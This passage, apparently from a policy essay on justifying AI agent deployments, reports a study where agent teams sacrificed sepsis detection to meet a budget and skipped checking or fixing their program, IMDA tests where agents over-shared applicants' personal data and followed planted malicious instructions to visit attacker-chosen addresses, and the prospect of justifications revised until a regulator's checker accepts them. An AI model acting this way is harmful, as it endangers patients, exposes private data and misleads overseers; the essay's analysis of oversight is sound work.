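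The researchers had made these goals incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. An agent that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 people and would miss at least half of the cases.

The teams chose money more often than the single agent did. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between one and five points for the two least capable. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's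 record on a different task.

The teams' software was also cheaper to run, so the teams weren't simply worse at the job. But the balance between lives and money shifted without anyone choosing it, which is a problem for deployers. A hospital that had justified the single agent's trade-off would get a very different one from the team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each team had one agent as manager and eight that wrote separate parts of the program. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem once they had noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the results on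 the news task less well.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review each other's work made little difference, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one agent took responsibility for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. Written requirements alone helped only modestly. Even with both measures, one model's teams were eight points behind a single agent on the news task.

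The tasks were artificial, and all the agents ran on Anthropic's models. Still, an ambulance service that divided its calls among several agents would have good reason to test the whole chain and to put someone in charge of what happens to the caller from start to finish.

Tests closer to everyday work have found other problems. Google and several Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. According to IMDA, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its records showed that it sometimes treated these details as relevant, or treated passing on all the information it had as a requirement. In a test with malicious instructions planted in outside material, an agent sometimes visited web addresses that an attacker could have chosen. Deployers can use both findings to see what to fix,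 but a justification would also need an error rate for human staff doing the same work, which neither finding includes.

### Keeping the reasons up to date

An organisation could justify each permission separately instead of justifying the agent as a whole. Dayos, a business software company, did something like this when it gave its own agent the job of answering internal IT requests. It scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The cost is an engineer's time on almost a third of requests and an audit of the automated ones every two weeks. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees,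 but IMDA's account of the project doesn't include how often the agent was wrong. (Dayos also sells the platform behind the agent.)

The ambulance service could likewise give one reason for letting the agent read addresses, another for letting it recommend an urgency level, and a much stronger one for letting it send ambulances alone. Every new permission would need a new reason, so there would be no argument about whether the system had changed enough to require one. Large organisations can reduce the paperwork by sorting agents into levels, as the drug company MSD does for its 75,000 employees, and giving agents that can do little a light review. But this approach would miss what happened with the handlers in month 10, because the agent's permissions had not changed.

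Model updates need a different check. At PwC Singapore, the team that built a report-drafting agent also watches for model changes and manages the updates. AEPD advises organisations to control when an update goes live and to be able to reverse it. The main burden is testing. The ambulance service could replay recordings of past emergencies after each update, but it would need a lot of them. If an update raised the agent's miss rate from 5% to 8%, it would miss about eight emergencies in 100 recordings instead of five, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 500 recordings, it would miss about 40 instead of 25, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Someone would have to collect those recordings and establish what was wrong with each patient. Waiting for the results could also delay an urgent security fix.

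Some agents' permissions already expire. The coding assistant from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has to ask again in each new session before it edits files. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director reauthorises a payroll agent every month and caps its total payments. These limits stop old permissions from piling up, but they don't require anyone to reconsider why the company uses an agent. Lawmakers could make the justification expire too, as San Francisco did when it limited police access to private cameras to a 15-month trial. Renewal takes staff time, and the service would have to keep enough trained handlers to take over as soon as approval lapsed.

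Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, limited the use of its coding agents until it had seen how they performed. In October 2025 it gave them only to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech was just starting to extend them to other agencies when IMDA described the project in May 2026, about seven months later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to Scale AI Projects in the Public Sector* (2026) also divides AI projects into stages, with questions to answer at each.

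A small trial limits harm but slows learning. If the ambulance agent took 5% of calls, it would handle about 100 life-threatening ones a year, too few to tell a 5% miss rate from 8%. To handle 500 a year, it would have to take a quarter of all calls. The service could learn faster by running the agent on every call while handlers made the decisions without seeing its output, although this would not show how handlers would respond to its advice.

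Logs could help show whether the promised benefit arrives. The Government of Canada wants every action an agent takes to be recorded in a system the agent can't alter. Such a log would show that the agent sent a caller to the back of the queue, but not that the caller was having a heart attack. To learn that, the ambulance service would have to match its calls with hospital diagnoses. This is expensive and means keeping more medical data for longer, and data protection authorities already worry about how much agents store. A service that promised to reduce missed emergencies should probably do it anyway, perhaps for a random sample of calls, since otherwise nobody could check whether it had kept its promise.

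*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating some of this through an independent register that ties each agent to a responsible person or organisation, with legal limits that software checks whenever the agent acts. That could stop an agent from exceeding its authority, but it couldn't establish whether granting the authority was wise. Governments would have to build the register, and the proposal hasn't been tested in practice. Blycha and colleagues also believe, though they give no figures, that most organisations have unapproved agents in use. If they are right, a duty that begins when managers propose a system will miss the agents that employees have already set up for themselves.

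### When AI writes the assessment

All these remedies mean writing and reading more documents, and AI can now do much of both. Cyber Sierra, a Singaporean company, built agents that fill in security and compliance questionnaires, which often have hundreds of repetitive questions. The agents search a company's policies, evidence and previous answers. According to IMDA, a job that usually took a large financial institution in Hong Kong more than 100 hours took 15 minutes with the agents. Early versions made mistakes because they relied on expired documents, so the developers labelled each document with its version and expiry date. Another model now checks whether the evidence supports each answer, and the system stops after three attempts if none produces a good enough answer.

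Most answers to a security questionnaire are already in the company's files, but the answer to "Why do you prefer an agent to assisted staff?" is there only if somebody has compared the two. If nobody has, a language model can still write a persuasive paragraph. Some of the value of a justification also comes from the thinking people do when they expect to explain themselves, as in Tetlock's experiment. A manager who signs a draft that took 15 minutes to produce may not have judged anything. On the other hand, copying out the data retention policy doesn't help managers think about difficult questions, such as those about heart attacks, and AI could give them more time for those questions by doing the copying.

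Using AI to check justifications might matter more than using it to write them. A regulator could use AI to compare each claim with the attached test results, find the same paragraph reworded under six questions, and list every change since the last version. If AI cut the review time for an application from ten working days to two, the regulator in the earlier example would need about nine reviewers instead of 45, and could repeat the review after every major update.

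But a deployer can use the same tools before it applies. Cyber Sierra's agents already revise their answers until another model accepts them, and a deployer could revise a weak justification until it passed the regulator's software checks. A model that checks whether the claims match the documents would also accept a misleading test, as long as the form described it accurately. The regulator therefore needs some evidence chosen by someone other than the deployer. It could keep a set of recorded emergency calls that the ambulance service has never seen, run them through the agent, and compare the number the agent misses with the number on the form.
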